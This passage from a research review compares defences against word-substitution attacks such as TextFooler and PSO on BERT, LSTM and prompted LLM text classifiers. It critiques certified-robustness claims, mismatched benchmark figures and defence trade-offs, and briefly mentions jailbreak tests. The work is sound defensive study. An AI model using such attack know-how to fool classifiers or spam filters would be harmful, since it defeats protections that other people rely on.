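Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the curvature, meaning how quickly the steepness itself changes. Their bound adds a second term:

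|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ·|δⱼ|·|δₖ|,

where T contains the limits on curvature and the second sum runs over all pairs of inputs. They describe the result as a tighter guarantee, but the extra term can only loosen it. M already limits the steepness at every possible input, so the first sum is enough on its own. Suppose there is one input, δ = 1, M = 0.5 and T = 0.4. The first bound is 0.5 and the second is 0.7. A curvature limit would help if the formula used the actual steepness at the given text in place of M. If that were 0.1, the bound would be 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

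Penalising curvature might still make a network more robust in practice, but the method depends on the architecture. Bouri and colleagues note that the curvature of a convolutional network with the common ReLU activation is zero almost everywhere, which leaves nothing to penalise. For the LSTM, they compute the bound only for the last step in each reading direction, so it does not directly cover a whole text.

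Both papers also use "certified" for accuracy measured under the particle-swarm attack PSO. Bouri and Saoud report 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, and Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics. These figures are not certificates, because they don't measure for how many texts the bound rules out a change of label.

The 90.7% also has a different denominator from the results beside it. Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that their model had classified correctly, so a model with a clean accuracy of 63.3% can score 90.7% under attack. The figures for the earlier method match those in the 2025 paper, where they appear to cover all sampled texts. Converting both results to attack success rates under PSO makes them comparable.

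| Test set | Network | Clean accuracy, growth bound | Clean accuracy, S-GBT | Success rate, growth bound | Success rate, S-GBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional | 90.2% | 79.4% | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.6% | 88.4% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers | Convolutional | 72.8% | 63.3% | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 73.0% | 66.4% | 6.0% | 10.2% |

The reported improvement of 23.4 points on Yahoo! Answers disappears. Across the three attacks, the older method has the lower attack success rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, and it also has higher clean accuracy.

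Bouri and Saoud also report an accuracy of 90.6% for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, only 1.5 points below its clean accuracy of 92.1%. A penalty on how much the outputs can change might simply make the model underconfident, which hides the output changes that the attack uses to guide its search. Rescaling the outputs before the attack would test this.

### Why results from different papers do not combine

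Sometimes a single setting explains why papers report different results. Zhao and Mao measured undefended BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler at 4.4%, Xu and colleagues at 5.6% and Zheng and colleagues at 6.1%, but Zhang and colleagues measured it at 25.3%. The last figure is higher because Zhang and colleagues let the attack change at most 15% of the words, which allows one change in a ten-word text. Without this limit, BERT scored 5.6%.

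AG News is harder to explain. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler in four papers that tested both plain BERT and InfoBERT.

| Source | Limit on changed words | BERT | InfoBERT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 30% | 19.1% | 31.8% | 12.7 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 30% | 10.2% | 35.5% | 25.3 |
| Hoang and colleagues | 30% | 36.8% | 47.5% | 10.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15% | 9.1% | 65.0% | 55.9 |

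Plain BERT did worst under the strictest limit on changed words, although a stricter limit should make the attack weaker. InfoBERT's advantage ranges from 11 to 56 points. FreeLB did better than PGD in the tests by Li, Xu and colleagues (31.6% against 24.8%), but far worse in those by Zhang and colleagues (13.6% against 59.0%). The training settings, the similarity checks and the limit on queries may all have contributed to these differences.

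Reruns of DTRL, a disentangling defence, are no more consistent. When Xu and colleagues retrained it, it scored 17.7% on SST-2 under TextFooler, almost the same as the 17.8% in Zhao and Mao's original paper. On MR it scored 13.1%, compared with the original 19.3%. Zhao and Mao chose their model by its accuracy on the test set, which could have raised their result. Researchers may also put less effort into tuning a competitor's method than their own. The difference could also be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run.

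Copying published results into a new table adds further errors. Yang and colleagues took most of their competitors' figures from the original papers. Their AG News results for plain BERT under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger match those of Li, Xu and colleagues, but the InfoBERT result beside them, 44.0%, differs from theirs. The apparent gain of 25 points therefore comes from comparing two different experiments.

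They also list ATINTER's result on AG News as 73.0% accuracy under attack and a 21.1% attack success rate. But Gupta and colleagues define their 73.0% as 100% minus the attack success rate, so the success rate is 27.0% and the accuracy under attack is about 69%.

The safest comparison is between models that the same researchers trained and attacked in the same way. Gains over plain BERT are not directly comparable across papers, because the experimental settings also affect how much room there is for improvement.

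### A shared benchmark

Li, Xu and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2021 by retraining existing defences and attacking them all under the same limits. The table shows part of their results for TextFooler. RanMASK hides random words in many copies of a text and combines the predictions.

| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, under attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
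| None (BERT) | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 93.0% | 28.2% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 92.0% | 19.2% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |

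FreeLB++ was the researchers' own method, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the others. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, it scored 41.8%, behind RanMASK at 49.5% and even plain augmentation at 42.9%.

The benchmark predates DTRL, DisIB and Subspace Defense, and the most similar method it includes is InfoBERT. Nguyen and Luu, Hoang and colleagues, and Li, Zhou and colleagues all adopted its attack limits, but their baselines still disagree. Undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler is 27.9%, 36.8% and 10.2% in these three papers, compared with 19.1% in the original benchmark. Sampling 1,000 texts explains only about 3 points in either direction. A more useful benchmark would also fix the trained baseline model, the test texts and the version of the attack software, so that researchers could reproduce the baseline before testing a new defence.

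### Other encoders

RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, are about as vulnerable as BERT. Gupta and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded on 95.2% of the SST-2 texts that BERT had classified correctly. The corresponding rates were 95.0% for RoBERTa and 97.1% for DistilBERT. When they put a rewriter trained on attacks against BERT in front of the other two models, without further training, the success rate fell to 74.9% for RoBERTa and 82.2% for DistilBERT, compared with 76.0% for BERT.

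A method that changes the model itself has to be retrained for each encoder, and its benefit may not carry over. For example, adversarial purification repeatedly masks words and fills the gaps. In results that Yang and colleagues collected from earlier work, its accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB was 81.5% with BERT but 54.3% with RoBERTa.

Xu and colleagues also tested DisIB on RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and ran a small test on older language models with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Neither test shows how DisIB would affect a large language model used as a text classifier, because the two encoders are close relatives of BERT and jailbreaks are a different threat from word substitution.

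### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a text by following instructions in a prompt. Yang and colleagues tested two such models, Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5, on 100 altered texts from each dataset. They adapted DDM by asking the model to mask suspicious words before classifying the text. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Test set | Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B + DDM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 + DDM |
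|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 75.1% | 82.3% | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| AG News | 69.4% | 86.7% | 70.9% | 89.9% |
| IMDB | 85.5% | 89.7% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| MR | 71.7% | 81.1% | 73.8% | 82.5% |

Without any defence, both models did far better than BERT, which scored 4.6% on SST-2 and 6.5% on MR in the same paper. But Yang and colleagues do not specify which model the attack queried. If it queried BERT, the table shows only how well the resulting texts transfer to other models, which can be a much weaker test. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, other classifiers were about as accurate on the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT as Llama3-8B is here.

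A direct attack can give a very different result. In the experiments with PURE, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 to 5.7%. But fine-tuning may also make a model depend more on a few words than prompting does, so the comparison does not show how robust a prompted model is.

The gains from DDM are also uncertain. With 100 texts, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Yang and colleagues give no clean accuracy for the language models. In the text, they give GPT-3.5's average gains as 6.0 points on SST-2, 6.0 on AG News, 2.1 on IMDB and 0.5 on MR, but in their table these are the gains against the four attacks on SST-2 alone. The table's average gain on AG News is 18.1 points. Llama3-8B and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, and newer models may respond differently.

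DTRL, DisIB and Subspace Defense were tested against word substitution on BERT and closely related models. PURE is the most similar defence with a result on a newer language model, and it hardly helped Qwen2.5.

In principle, a defender could attach DTRL's or DisIB's encoders to the final vector of any model with public weights. A fair test would involve fine-tuning the model with and without the defence, then running a fresh attack on each version. Customers usually cannot access the internal vectors of a model offered only through an online service, but they can still rewrite or mask the text before sending it.

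### Choosing a defence

Augmentation, DTRL and ATINTER need thousands of attacked texts, which rules them out for some users, while FreeLB++, DisIB and the plain bottleneck need only ordinary labelled texts. A small dataset limits a rewriter in particular. On MR, Gupta and colleagues trained a rewriter on about 10,000 MR texts, and TextFooler's attack success rate was 78.9%. With a rewriter trained on the much larger SST-2, the rate was 70.7%. Someone with few examples may therefore do better with a rewriter trained on a similar task, although the SST-2 rewriter hardly helped on MNLI's sentence pairs.

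Defences add computing time to training or to the classification of each text. FreeLB++ multiplies training time but doesn't slow classification, so it suits a filter that handles many texts. Masking takes extra time to find the suspicious words in each text. Yang and colleagues found that on AG News, DDM increased training time by 11% and made classification 38% slower. On SST-2 and IMDB, classification took nearly twice as long.

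How much clean accuracy to give up depends on how common attacks are. With interval bound propagation, the LSTM tested by Bouri and Saoud classified 77.6% of unmodified IMDB reviews correctly and 67.5% under PWWS. Without a defence, the figures were 89.1% and 0.2%. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defence reduces the total only when attackers have altered more than about 15% of incoming texts. For a filter that is rarely attacked, a defence such as FreeLB++ that preserves clean accuracy is a better choice, even if it stops fewer attacks.

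A guarantee is worth the trade-offs when one missed attack would be serious and the defender can specify in advance which substitutions matter. Its usefulness then depends on what share of individual texts the method certifies, and for which candidate sets. Spammers choose their own words, so that share is a poor guide to how many of their messages will get through. A fresh attack on the finished classifier is more informative.
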